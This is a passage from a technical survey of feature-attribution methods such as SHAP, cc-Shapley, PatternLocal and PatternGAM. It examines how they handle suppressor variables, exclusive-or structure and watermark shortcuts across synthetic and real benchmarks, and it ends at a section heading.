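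Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each version has its place, and they give an example of each. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal scores. This was guaranteed, because resetting a feature in a logistic regression changes the log odds by exactly its marginal SHAP score, so no other order can lower the predicted risk faster. The test also measured only the model's prediction, not whether the applicants would repay.

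The second example used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model tended to use one gene from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP spread the credit to other genes in the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40.

Being "true to the data" is a different requirement from the association property, since conditional SHAP also assigns importance to the suppressor in the Gaussian problem. The two sides in this debate disagree mainly about correlated features that the model does not use.

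The marginal version has since become the usual choice. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes it as dominant in recent work, and according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP use it by default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it the natural choice for debugging, whereas Haufe and colleagues say that debugging requires the association property, which marginal SHAP lacks. The first seems to use "debugging" to mean finding inputs that move the output unexpectedly, while Haufe and colleagues seem to mean finding features that have nothing to do with the target.

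*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) makes the plainest case that an importance measure should describe the model. It argues that the measure should interpret the fitted function it is given, and that if the function is poor, the problem is with the function. For a linear model, the paper's preferred measure is the variance of each feature's own term. In the Gaussian problem, this gives 1.80 for x₁ and 0.51 for the suppressor, which add up to far more than the output's variance of 1.29.

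Zhu and Apley defend importance scores that don't add up to the output's variance. If two features' contributions nearly cancel in the training data, scores forced to add up to that variance could be near zero for both. But the contributions may stop cancelling as soon as someone changes one feature independently of the other. This risk is also the best reason to report a suppressor, because its correction is only right while the noise it tracks stays the same.

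The drawback of marginal methods is that they evaluate the model on inputs that cannot occur. Suppose again that x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, and that y is always +1 or −1. With x₁ = 1.3 and x₂ = 0.3, the model correctly outputs 1. If we replace x₂ with −0.4 from another case, it outputs 1.7, which is not a possible value of the target. In the real data, a change in the disturbance d shifts both features equally, so the output stays at 1.

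### Whether a model uses a feature that it cancels

Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" a suppressor, and a kitchen scale raises the same puzzle. The scale has to weigh the bowl in order to subtract it, but it shows the same weight of flour whether the bowl is light or heavy. Similarly, the best model's output does not vary with the suppressor.

Janzing and colleagues' distinction between a model's input and the real-world quantity it records resolves much of this. Changing only the recorded value of the suppressor changes the output, so the function depends on that input, but changing the quantity itself also changes the other feature, and the output stays the same. Whether the model "uses" the suppressor therefore depends on which change is meant.

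The difference has practical consequences when the suppressor is a protected attribute. Haufe and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives weight to such an attribute to make its output independent of it. An auditor who sees the weight might demand that the company delete the attribute, but this would make the decisions depend on it more. With the numbers from the Gaussian problem, the model's output has no correlation with x₂ when x₂ is an input, but a correlation of 0.53 when the model uses only x₁.

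Chen and colleagues looked at the converse case. They trained a model on health survey data to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with features the model does have. They suggest that this could help detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute. An auditor therefore needs to know both whether the attribute is an input and whether the output varies with it.

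It is clearer to say that the model needs x₂ to interpret x₁, because this describes the dependence without implying that x₂ is evidence about the target.

### Exclusive-or

Two features can be useless separately and useful together, as Guyon and Elisseeff's 2003 introduction to feature selection showed using the exclusive-or relation. An example of this relation is a hallway light with two switches that is on when exactly one switch is up. Suppose each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. If you know the position of only one switch, the chance that the light is on is still 50 percent, but if you know both, you can tell whether it is on.

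Martin and Haufe make the same argument with a product, y = x₁ × x₂, where each input is an independent fair coin flip. The example fails with the printed input values, 0 and 1, because the product is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so learning that x₁ = 1 raises the probability of y = 1 from 25 to 50 percent. It works with inputs of +1 and −1, because the product then averages zero whatever x₁ is. That product is −1 exactly when the inputs differ, so it is exclusive-or with different labels.

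This case puts the main definitions at odds:

| Feature | Association property | Minimal axiom | Marginal SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor that the model includes | No credit | Credit | Credit |
| Suppressor that the model leaves out | No credit | Credit | No credit |
| Redundant correlate that the model leaves out | Credit allowed | No credit | No credit |
| Either input of an exclusive-or model | No credit | Credit | Credit |

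The last row is a serious problem for the association property as a general requirement. Haufe and colleagues' own example of scientific discovery involves a disease that depends on a complex interaction of several unknown genetic factors. If the interaction were an exclusive-or, a method with the property could not identify any of them as important. The property would also exclude good targets for intervention, since flipping either switch always changes the light.

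A defender could reply that a perfect balance is rare. If the second switch is up 60 percent of the time, the light is on in 40 percent of cases when the first switch is up and 60 percent when it is down. The first switch now has a marginal association with the light, so the property allows it to receive credit. But a method that scored features by the strength of this association would still give the switch a low score.

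Exclusive-or also shows that no amount of data on x₁, x₂ and y can reveal which of them was produced from the other two. Suppose y is one bit of a secret message, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The sender picks a random key bit x₂ and transmits x₁, which is the message bit if the key is 0 and the opposite bit if the key is 1. Anyone who has both x₁ and x₂ can recover the message, but neither alone gives any information about it. The three bits occur in the same combinations, with the same frequencies, as the two switches and the light.

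The causes differ, however. Both switches affect the light, but the key only disturbs the transmission and has no effect on the message, so it is a suppressor. Models trained on the two data sets would be identical, and no one could distinguish a cause from a suppressor by any calculation from the data or the model.

### The causal structure of Horst's suppressors

Kim (2019), in *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables*, asked which causal diagrams could produce the correlations in Horst's pilot example. Kim assumed that both abilities come before the navigation they predict. If technical ability affected navigation, the link between verbal and technical ability would carry through and show up as a correlation between verbal ability and navigation, which the example lacks. (Kim sets aside effects that happen to cancel exactly.) That leaves a hidden common cause:

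verbal ability → technical ability ← hidden cause → navigation

Verbal and technical ability could also share a hidden cause of their own. Either way, technical ability is a collider, like the glucose reading, but its second incoming arrow comes from a cause of the target rather than from the target.

In this diagram, verbal ability meets the definition of an instrumental variable, which is related to a treatment and could be related to the outcome only through it. Kim points out that two fields give opposite advice about such variables. Psychologists recommend adding suppressors to a regression because they improve prediction. Researchers who estimate causal effects warn against adding instruments as ordinary controls because this amplifies any bias from hidden common causes.

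Nickerson and Brown's example shows how both can be right. Adding the suppressor improves the prediction and raises the first feature's weight from 0.44 to 0.69. If Kim's diagram is correct, the first feature has no effect on the outcome, so the higher weight is a worse estimate of its effect. A suppressor can therefore mislead people about the feature it corrects as well as about itself.

### Causal-context Shapley values

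Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, builds the causal diagram into the scores. An ordinary Shapley calculation treats every revealed value as an observation. Martin and Haufe separate the feature under study from the features already revealed, which they call its context. They still observe the feature under study, but they treat the context as if someone had set it by hand, which cuts it off from its usual causes. The notation for setting values by hand is "do":

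importance of xⱼ in context S = E[y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[y | do(S)]

The final score averages this difference over all possible contexts, with the usual Shapley weights.

We score breakfast in the context of the glucose reading by imagining that someone writes 125 on the lab report without testing the patient. The number no longer reflects diabetes or breakfast, so learning what the patient ate leaves the probability of diabetes at 15 percent, and breakfast scores zero. We score the reading in the context of breakfast by imagining that the clinic makes the patient fast. The reading still responds to diabetes, and a value of 125 raises the probability from 15 to 99.8 percent.

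For the fasting patient with that reading, breakfast's score falls from 46 points to zero. Martin and Haufe write that the suppressor's information now counts towards the reading, but the reading scores 39 under both methods. None of breakfast's 46 points move to the reading, so the scores account for only 39 points of the 85-point rise in probability. They acknowledge that their scores do not generally add up to the total.

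cc-Shapley distinguishes the switches from the cipher. When y = 1, ordinary Shapley values assign 0.25 to every input in both cases. cc-Shapley also assigns 0.25 to both switches and to the transmitted bit, but it assigns zero to the key.

This result also means that cc-Shapley lacks the association property in its strict form, since neither the switches nor the transmitted bit has a marginal association with the target. Martin and Haufe prove a slightly different property, that a feature gets zero attribution if every path from it to the target contains a collider. The two properties are equivalent only when every path without a collider produces a marginal association, which is not the case for exclusive-or.

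Most earlier causal versions of Shapley values do not solve the breakfast problem. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) measures the total effect of setting features on the model's output, including effects that pass through other features. Martin and Haufe applied it to the glucose model and found that large breakfasts still appeared to protect against diabetes. Another version, do-Shapley, measures effects on the target itself. It gives zero to breakfast and to the glucose reading, because neither causes diabetes.

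Martin and Haufe's version of asymmetric Shapley values, which refers to the target instead of the model's output, does solve it. The method reveals causes before their effects, so breakfast comes first and gets zero, and the glucose reading gets the full 85 points. Martin and Haufe object that the method treats indirect links inconsistently, because it credits a feature that affects the target through an intermediate step but not one that the target affects through an intermediate step.

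Martin and Haufe also tested their method, cc-Shapley, on a simulated clinic where a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values gave a high index negative scores, because a high index is another possible explanation for high blood sugar. The cc-Shapley scores were positive and equaled the index's marginal association with diabetes. The method always gives the marginal association when the context features affect neither the target nor the feature under study.

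The paper's one real data set contains protein concentrations, sorted into three levels, with a causal diagram from earlier research. The task was to predict the level of a protein called PKA from seven others. Considered alone, a high level of the protein PKC was associated with slightly more PKA. Ordinary Shapley values gave PKC mixed or negative relevance, while cc-Shapley kept the slight positive relation. For a related protein, P38, ordinary Shapley values were negative at many high levels, while cc-Shapley values stayed closer to P38's relation to PKA when considered alone. The results for Jnk were similar under both methods.

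These results show that the choice of method matters outside toy examples, but they are weak evidence that the new scores are right. Nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins. Martin and Haufe judged the results partly by their similarity to each protein's marginal association, which they had argued is an insufficient measure of importance. They also calculated the scores on data simulated from a model fitted to the diagram, so any error in the diagram would carry over to the scores.

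The method needs a causal diagram that includes every common cause, so it can't be applied to Kim's explanation of the pilots unless someone measures the hidden cause. The number of contexts doubles with each added feature, and every context requires new models. The method is even harder to apply to images, because a pixel that shows a horse in one picture may show grass in the next and so has no fixed place in a causal diagram.

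## Experiments on data where the informative features are known

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for the proteins that Martin and Haufe studied, or for the features in almost any real data set. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the data themselves. They decide which features carry a signal about the target, add noise of a known kind, train a model and run attribution methods on it. They can then compare the scores with the features they chose, without asking anyone which features look important.

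Such an experiment can show that suppression is sufficient to make a method credit uninformative features, but not how often this happens in other data, because the experimenter put the suppressors there. Discussing their own benchmark, Wilming and colleagues consider the effect of suppressors in practice hard to estimate. They expect that it may differ considerably between fields and recommend simulations that imitate each field's data.

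### A disturbance with its own corner

Their benchmark, from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, extends the two-feature problem to images of 8 by 8 pixels. Each image is a weighted sum:

image = λ₁ × signal pattern × y + λ₂ × distractor pattern × ρ + λ₃ × noise

Here y is the class, +1 or −1, and ρ is a random number unrelated to it. The distractor is a disturbance with a fixed shape, which overlaps with the signal in one corner:

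- Upper left: signal and distractor
- Lower left: signal only
- Upper right: distractor only

The upper right corner is therefore a suppressor, which a model can use to subtract the distractor from the upper left. Any importance assigned to the right half of the image is a false positive. The remaining noise is correlated across all 64 pixels, so other pixels can also help cancel it.

Wilming and colleagues generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. At the highest strength, the signal had a weight of 8 percent, and the distractor and the noise had weights of 46 percent each. They trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each data set and used the other 200 to test the classifiers and calculate attributions. The classifiers were almost always right at the highest signal strength and performed at chance level without a signal.

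The main score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel gets a higher importance than a randomly chosen uninformative one. Random importances score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. LIME and permutation importance levelled off near 0.6 even as the signal grew stronger. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. The activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution approached 1.

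AUROC penalizes methods that mark only a few pixels, such as permutation importance, because they miss many informative ones. A model may not need every informative pixel, so missing some is not necessarily a fault. Wilming and colleagues therefore also measured what fraction of the highest-scoring pixels were informative. By this measure, the gaps between methods were smaller, but the ranking was similar.

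In heat maps from one randomly chosen data set, permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation gave the distractor-only corner much more importance than the signal-only corner. SHAP also assigned importance to the distractor-only corner, although Wilming and colleagues used the version that accounts for correlations. In a second experiment, they removed the signal from the lower left, so the classifier had to extract all of the signal from the corner that also contained the distractor. This made cancelling the noise more important, and the methods assigned even more importance to suppressors.

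The near-perfect scores of the pattern-based methods are less impressive than they look, because the benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the class, and in a linear problem the activation pattern measures almost exactly that association. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that each pixel's plain covariance with the class is enough to produce an optimal map by their metrics.

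PatternNet and PatternAttribution also produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole data set, and the map barely resembled the image. This does not make the maps less accurate when the signal is always in the same place, but it would in photographs where the object's position varies.

### Tetrominoes on smooth noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, used larger images, 64 by 64 pixels, and problems that a linear model can't solve. The signal consists of tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, and there are four tasks:

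- Linear: a T near the top left in one class and an L near the bottom right in the other.
- Multiplicative: the same shapes in the same places, but they scale the background instead of adding to it.
- Moving shapes: a T or an L anywhere in the image, in any of four orientations.
- Exclusive-or: both shapes in every image. In one class they are both brighter or both darker than the background, and in the other one is brighter and one darker.

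The background is independent noise at every pixel, the same kind of noise after blurring, or a grey photograph. Blurring creates the suppressors by correlating the noise in nearby pixels. After the blurring that Clark and colleagues applied, the correlation is above 0.99 for adjacent pixels and about 0.78 for pixels ten apart. A model can therefore estimate the noise under a shape from the pixels around it, which is impossible when the noise is independent.

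The classifiers' accuracy suggests that they did this. In the linear task, the simplest classifier was right 89.7 percent of the time on independent noise, where the shapes had a weight of 0.03. On blurred noise it was right every time, although the shapes had a weight of only 0.02. Blurred noise doesn't average out over a small area, so adding up the brightness at each shape's position would have been barely better than guessing. The classifier must have been subtracting some pixels from others.

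Clark and colleagues applied sixteen attribution methods to three types of model. They measured the share of importance that fell on the shapes and how far the importance would have to move to match them. In most cases the scores were lower and more variable on blurred noise. The drop was clearest in the moving-shapes task for the share of importance on the shapes.

However, that comparison changes the strength of the shapes as well as the background. Clark and colleagues set the strength separately for each background so that the classifiers reached at least 80 percent accuracy. In the moving-shapes task, the shapes had a weight of 0.575 on independent noise and only 0.375 on blurred noise, so some of the drop may be due to fainter shapes.

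An experiment in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* avoids this problem. It used a small version of the exclusive-or task, kept the weight of the shapes at 0.2, and gradually replaced independent noise with blurred noise. As the share of blurred noise increased, scores got worse for every method except PatternLocal, which was designed to handle suppressors. This is the best evidence from these images that correlation in the background itself leads to false credit.

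Clark and colleagues also compared the attribution methods with edge detectors, which do not use the model. A Laplace filter, which responds to sudden changes in brightness, beat nearly all the attribution methods on images with blurred noise in the moving-shapes and exclusive-or tasks. A sharp shape is easy to find against a smooth background, so a high score on these images is weak evidence that a method reveals anything about the model.

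No attribution method was best in every task. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well in the linear task and best in the exclusive-or task, where the shapes stayed in place, but they did worse when the shapes moved. Models with similar accuracy could produce very different attribution maps.

### What the benchmarks count as correct

These benchmarks count a feature as important only if it has a marginal association with the target, which excludes suppressors by definition. Their scores therefore measure how well each method agrees with that definition. If importance meant strong relevance instead, the upper right corner in Wilming and colleagues' images would be a correct answer, and permutation importance would deserve credit for finding it.

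*XAI-TRIS* doesn't follow its own standard consistently. In the exclusive-or task, every pixel of a shape is as likely to be brightened as darkened in either class, so no single pixel has a marginal association with the class. Clark and colleagues are wrong to say that their definition of the important pixels is equivalent to Wilming and colleagues' here, because the shapes count as important only under a looser clause that also accepts features related to the target "by construction". The clause is sensible, since a map that ignored the shapes would be useless. But it makes the right answer wherever the experimenter drew a shape, and a method that strictly had the association property would fail the task.

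Most of this work comes from one research group. Stefan Haufe, who helped develop the activation pattern, co-authored both benchmarks and the remedies tested on them. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a benchmarking platform from the same group, also attributes the lower scores on blurred noise to suppressors. The group has published its code, so others can rerun the experiments, but the tasks and scores it chose reflect its view of what explanations are for.

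### PatternLocal

The activation pattern gives one map for a whole data set and assumes a linear model. PatternLocal, which its developers presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, adapts it to single predictions of non-linear models. It works in three steps:

1. Fit a linear model that imitates the original model near the case in question, as LIME does.
2. Calculate this simple model's output for real training examples, giving more weight to those close to the case.
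3. Regress each feature on that output, and use the slope as the feature's score.

With the usual form of regularisation, the slope is

score of feature j = covariance of xⱼ with the simple model's output / (variance of the output + λ),

where λ is a constant that keeps the estimate stable when there are few examples nearby. The regression uses the simple model's output instead of the true labels because the labels would explain the task, whatever the model had learned.

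The paper illustrates the method with an exclusive-or problem that includes a suppressor:

x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so the best model calculates (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) and checks whether the result is positive. When s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradient gives the three features weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, so the suppressor gets as much weight as x₁. But the simple model's output is x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = s₁ + 2s₂, because d cancels out. This output has no covariance with x₃, and PatternLocal's scores are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 0.

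The paper presents this as a proof for a neighbourhood of any width, but the calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set, and these change when only nearby examples count. If s₁, s₂ and d all have a standard deviation of 1, and the example weights follow a Gaussian curve with the same standard deviation, the ratio is about 1 : 1.57 : 0.29. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the scores approach the gradient, and the suppressor regains its full score.

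The width of the neighbourhood therefore matters, and the researchers chose it using the true shapes, which someone with real data wouldn't have. For each data set, they tried 200 combinations of settings and kept the one whose maps were closest to those shapes on a separate set of images. They tuned the competing methods in the same way, but LIME had only one setting to adjust and several others had none.

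After this tuning, PatternLocal clearly beat all the other methods on the exclusive-or task and on the moving-shapes task with independent noise. On the moving-shapes task with blurred noise, it was much better than the other attribution methods but no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes worse.

### Synthetic brain lesions

The PatternLocal paper also used a more realistic benchmark, published by Oliveira and colleagues in 2024. They took brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults and inserted three to five artificial lesions into each image. The lesions in an image are either all compact or all irregular, and the model has to tell which. The experimenters know where the lesions are, and the surrounding anatomy is real.

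The table gives some of the results for a model with over 90 percent accuracy. Distance is how far the importance would have to move on average to match the lesions, as a fraction of the greatest distance between two pixels. Lower numbers are better in every column. The last two columns count only regions with an importance above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

| Method | Distance, all regions | Importance outside lesions, all regions | Distance, top regions | Importance outside lesions, top regions |
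|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 90% | 0.158 | 55% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

Over all regions, PatternLocal beat only LIME and did worse than even the edge detector. It had the smallest distance only when the comparison was limited to the top regions. Even then, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP put a smaller share of their importance outside the lesions, though their results varied greatly from scan to scan. According to the paper, the top regions are the realistic comparison because people often look only at those. PatternLocal and LIME were also at a disadvantage because they scored patches of the image instead of single pixels, and a patch rarely fits the outline of a lesion.

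These images are a poor test of suppression. Healthy tissue around a lesion could help a model correct for the tissue underneath, but there is no matching set of images without that relationship. The results show that all the methods assign much of the importance to the wrong places, but they don't show why.

The published abstract of *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* also mentions a test on electrical brain recordings of people imagining movements, and describes the resulting explanations as "physiologically plausible". Benchmarks with known answers are meant to replace plausibility as a standard, though there may be no better standard for real recordings.

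### PatternGAM

In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) study generalised additive models, which people often choose because they seem to need no separate explanation. These models transform each feature with its own curve and add up the results, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. Users plot the curves and read them as the relation between each feature and the target, but a suppressor's curve isn't flat even though the suppressor alone is unrelated to the target.

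Their method, PatternGAM, replaces a feature's value in the activation pattern with the height of its curve. The score is the covariance of that height with the model's output, divided by the output's variance. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) explain in their slides that these scores are hard to compare because the curves can have any scale, so they also fit a logistic regression for each feature, with the height of its curve as the only input, and redraw the curve with the new coefficient. For a classical suppressor, the coefficient should be close to zero and the new curve should be flat. For a feature in negative suppression, the coefficient is negative, which turns the curve upside down and restores the direction of the feature's own association with the target.

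This refit can only stretch, flatten or flip a curve. If a feature's own relation to the target were U-shaped, but the model used the feature mainly linearly, to cancel noise, the refitted curve could be flat even though the feature was informative.

On *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues report significant improvements over popular attribution methods and over the usual reading of the curves. Their new version of the distance score doesn't penalise a map for leaving out informative pixels. This suits models that need only some of those pixels, but the score most favours methods that leave out many pixels.

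### Whitening the data

Suppressors depend on correlations between features, so another possible remedy is to remove the correlations before training. Whitening does this by replacing the features with uncorrelated combinations of them that have equal variance. Some versions change each feature as little as possible, so that a map of the new features still looks like the original image.

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* tested four kinds of whitening and a related technique, partial regression, on the blurred 8 by 8 images of *XAI-TRIS*. Partial regression replaces each feature with the part of it that the other features can't predict. The study trained new models on the transformed images and applied the same sixteen attribution methods. Averaged over all tasks and methods, three kinds of whitening brought the scores nearly back to their level on independent noise. Partial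 regression and Cholesky whitening, which processes the pixels in a fixed order, helped less. The benefit varied considerably between attribution methods.

The same study found almost the opposite in the two-feature Gaussian problem. There only partial regression reduced the suppressor's weight to zero, and the study concludes that whitening offers no fundamental protection against false credit. (Cholesky whitening should also succeed if it processes the suppressor first. The formula printed for that order gives a different answer, apparently because it assigns the signal to the wrong feature.)

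In the running example, with both features rescaled to the same spread, sphering, the most common kind of whitening, lowers the weight on the second feature from 0.53 to 0.39 times the weight on the first. But it also mixes some of x₁ into the second feature, which now has a correlation of −0.32 with the target. Because this new feature is informative, a method with the association property could credit it, but it would be a mistake to read its score as a score for the original x₂. In an image, a background pixel can similarly take on some of the signal from a nearby shape.

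Partial regression replaces x₁ with x₁ − 1.012·x₂, which is already the best model's output, so the new classifier needs no other input. The subtraction now happens during data preparation, so an attribution method applied to the classifier doesn't account for it. If x₂ stopped tracking the noise in x₁, the predictions would get worse, just as they would have before.

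## Experiments that compare noise cancelling with other causes of attribution

In ordinary photographs, suppression is only one possible reason for a high attribution score. A real case, similar to the horse pictures with an agency's name in the corner, shows how hard it is to tell these reasons apart.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique for summarising the contents of an image. For some horse pictures, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but a source tag in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

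The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which greatly weakened the Fisher-vector model's "horse" prediction but left the deep network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector model's answer changed from car to horse.

Cutting and pasting the tag showed that the model had learned a shortcut. The researchers used the heat map to decide where to cut, but the map alone was not proof, because it might have highlighted the tag even if tags had been just as common in pictures of cars. The deep network's map of the same picture did not centre on the tag, which suggests that the tag's visibility does not fully explain the first model's map, but the two models also differ in design. A better control would be a model of the same design, trained on pictures where the tag is unrelated to horses.

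### Cats, dogs and a watermark

*Feature salience*, from the group behind the benchmarks, supplies that control. Its researchers trained small convolutional networks, a standard kind of image classifier, on 9,600 pictures to tell cats from dogs. They made three versions of the pictures, which differed only in a light, translucent watermark:

- Class-linked: the watermark is on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats.
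- Unrelated: it is on 50 percent of each.
- Absent: no picture has it.

They then applied five attribution methods to test pictures with and without the watermark: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients), Deconvolution (another name for DeConvNet) and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, ε and αβ. For each picture, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average importance of all pixels, ignoring signs. A score of 1 means that the area has the same average importance as the whole picture.

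The paper sets out four rival explanations for a high score, each with its own prediction, and allows that several or none might hold:

- Informativeness: models trained with the class-linked watermark should have the highest scores. When the watermark is always in the same place, its absence is as good a clue as its presence, so the area should score similarly on pictures with and without it.
- Suppression: models trained with the unrelated watermark should score clearly higher than models that never saw one, and probably a little lower than the class-linked models.
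- Novelty: scores should be high only when a model that never saw a watermark meets one.
- Visual salience: watermarked pictures should score higher whatever the training data, because the watermark stands out.

The scores on watermarked pictures, averaged over cats and dogs, were as follows.

| Method | Class-linked in training | Unrelated in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
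| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Relevance propagation, ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Relevance propagation, αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

On pictures without a watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2. A Laplace filter, which uses no model, gave scores of 1.7 on watermarked pictures and 1.1 on the others. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

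Across all the models, whether the test picture had a watermark explained from 45 percent (Deconvolution) to 67 percent (the ε variant) of the variation in the scores. Whether the watermark had been linked to the class or unrelated to it in training explained at most 3 percent. The paper concludes that visual salience is the main driver of attribution.

The 3 percent figure understates the effect of training because it pools pictures with and without a watermark, and the large difference between the two kinds of picture reduces the share due to training. Among watermarked pictures alone, that share is roughly 10 to 20 percent, judging by the published means and standard errors. With the αβ variant, the class-linked and unrelated models are about one standard deviation apart. What the models learned therefore had a real effect, but the two groups still overlap heavily, and a developer with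 a single model has no second group to compare it with.

In every row, models trained with the unrelated watermark had the lowest scores of the three, whereas suppression predicted they would have the middle ones. Novelty did better, since the watermark's scores were highest in models that had never seen one, but it can't explain why the scores were also well above average in the other models.

### How little there was to cancel

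How strongly this counts as evidence against suppression in general partly depends on how much a model could have gained by cancelling the watermark. The classifiers' accuracy gives a rough estimate of that gain. The AUROC here is the percentage of dog-and-cat pairs in which the classifier gives the dog the higher "dog" score.

| Watermark in training | Tested on class-linked | Tested on unrelated | Tested on none |
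|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Unrelated | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first row shows a shortcut. The class-linked models lost 13 points when the watermark stopped being a clue.

Only the middle column bears on suppression. On pictures with the unrelated watermark, models trained on such pictures scored 88.6 and models that had never seen one scored 87.1, so training with the watermark cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 12.9 to 11.4 percent. In the two-feature Gaussian problem, the suppressor cuts that share from 5.7 to 0.4 percent. The small gain for the cats and dogs may not come from cancelling, because a network can also learn to rely less on the area the watermark spoils. The low scores of these models fit that explanation rather well.

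The design is also weak as a test of suppression because the unrelated models differ from those that never saw a watermark in both their opportunity to learn to cancel it and the watermark's novelty. Novelty evidently raised the scores, so it could have hidden a smaller effect of suppression. A cleaner experiment would make the watermark familiar to every model and vary only how much it obscures.

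The other weakness is that the watermark overlaps the picture. The cat or dog is still visible under the logo, at 20 to 40 percent of its original contrast. A high score for the area might therefore reflect the animal, the watermark or noise cancelling. In Wilming and colleagues' benchmark, the disturbance was alone in one corner, so attribution due to cancelling was easy to recognise.

So suppression was not the main reason for the credit in this experiment, and a watermark can get high attribution scores without it. But we can't conclude much from the experiment about data like the glucose readings, where there is much more noise to cancel.

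The evidence for salience is also inconclusive, because watermarks affected even the models trained without them, as the bottom row of the table shows. Their AUROC fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half the pictures had a watermark, and to 84.7 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. Apparently the watermark shifted these models' predictions towards "cat". If so, accurate attributions should assign it some importance. *Feature salience* describes attributions as "largely independent of the actual model", but its results could also occur if the models respond to anything bright and sharp-edged and the attribution methods reflect this correctly.

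### Inverted colours and brighter pictures

The researchers repeated the watermark experiment with inverted colour coding, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures contained the same information, and the classifiers were about as accurate as before. Yet Gradient SHAP and the ε variant now assigned less importance to the watermarked area when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for models trained on watermarked pictures. Deconvolution and the αβ variant still assigned the area more importance when the watermark was present.

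Much of this follows from how the methods calculate scores. Integrated gradients scales a pixel's score by its distance from the baseline, here zero. If a watermark pixel has the value 0.8 and the gradient is 0.1, its score is 0.08. With inverted coding, the value is 0.2 and the gradient of an equivalent model is −0.1, so the score is −0.02, a quarter of the size. For a dark pixel, inverting the coding makes the score larger in size instead.

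The ε variant behaves similarly because, in common networks without constant offsets, it amounts to multiplying the gradient by the input, as *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) showed. Deconvolution doesn't multiply by the pixel's value, which would explain why it didn't reverse.

A baseline of zero means black under the usual coding and white under the inverted one, so the scores measure what would change if a pixel were black in the first case and white in the second. A pale watermark is far from black and close to white. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) had already reported that integrated gradients with a black baseline underestimates the importance of dark pixels. The reversal is thus partly a known effect of the baseline. It can still mislead users, because most of them keep the default baseline and read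 a bright patch on the map as something the model learned.

The second study in the paper changed the lightness of whole pictures. It used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In the class-linked version, the researchers darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. In the unrelated version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. They then measured how much importance the methods assigned to the lightness values.

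The class-linked models relied heavily on lightness. Their AUROC fell from 96.8 on pictures like those in training to 64.3 when lightness was unrelated to the class. Even so, four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the model was trained. Multiplying by the input would produce the same pattern, since brighter pictures have higher lightness values.

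Deconvolution was the exception. For the class-linked models, it gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures than in normal ones, while for the other models it showed no noticeable difference. This is the pattern we would expect if attribution depended on informativeness. The result comes from only one method in one of the two studies, and deconvolution did give the watermark importance regardless of training, but it is evidence against treating salience as a single cause that affects all methods alike.

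This study did not test suppression any better. Models trained on pictures with unrelated changes in lightness reached an AUROC of 89.1 on such pictures, compared with 87.7 for models trained without those changes.

### Edge detectors

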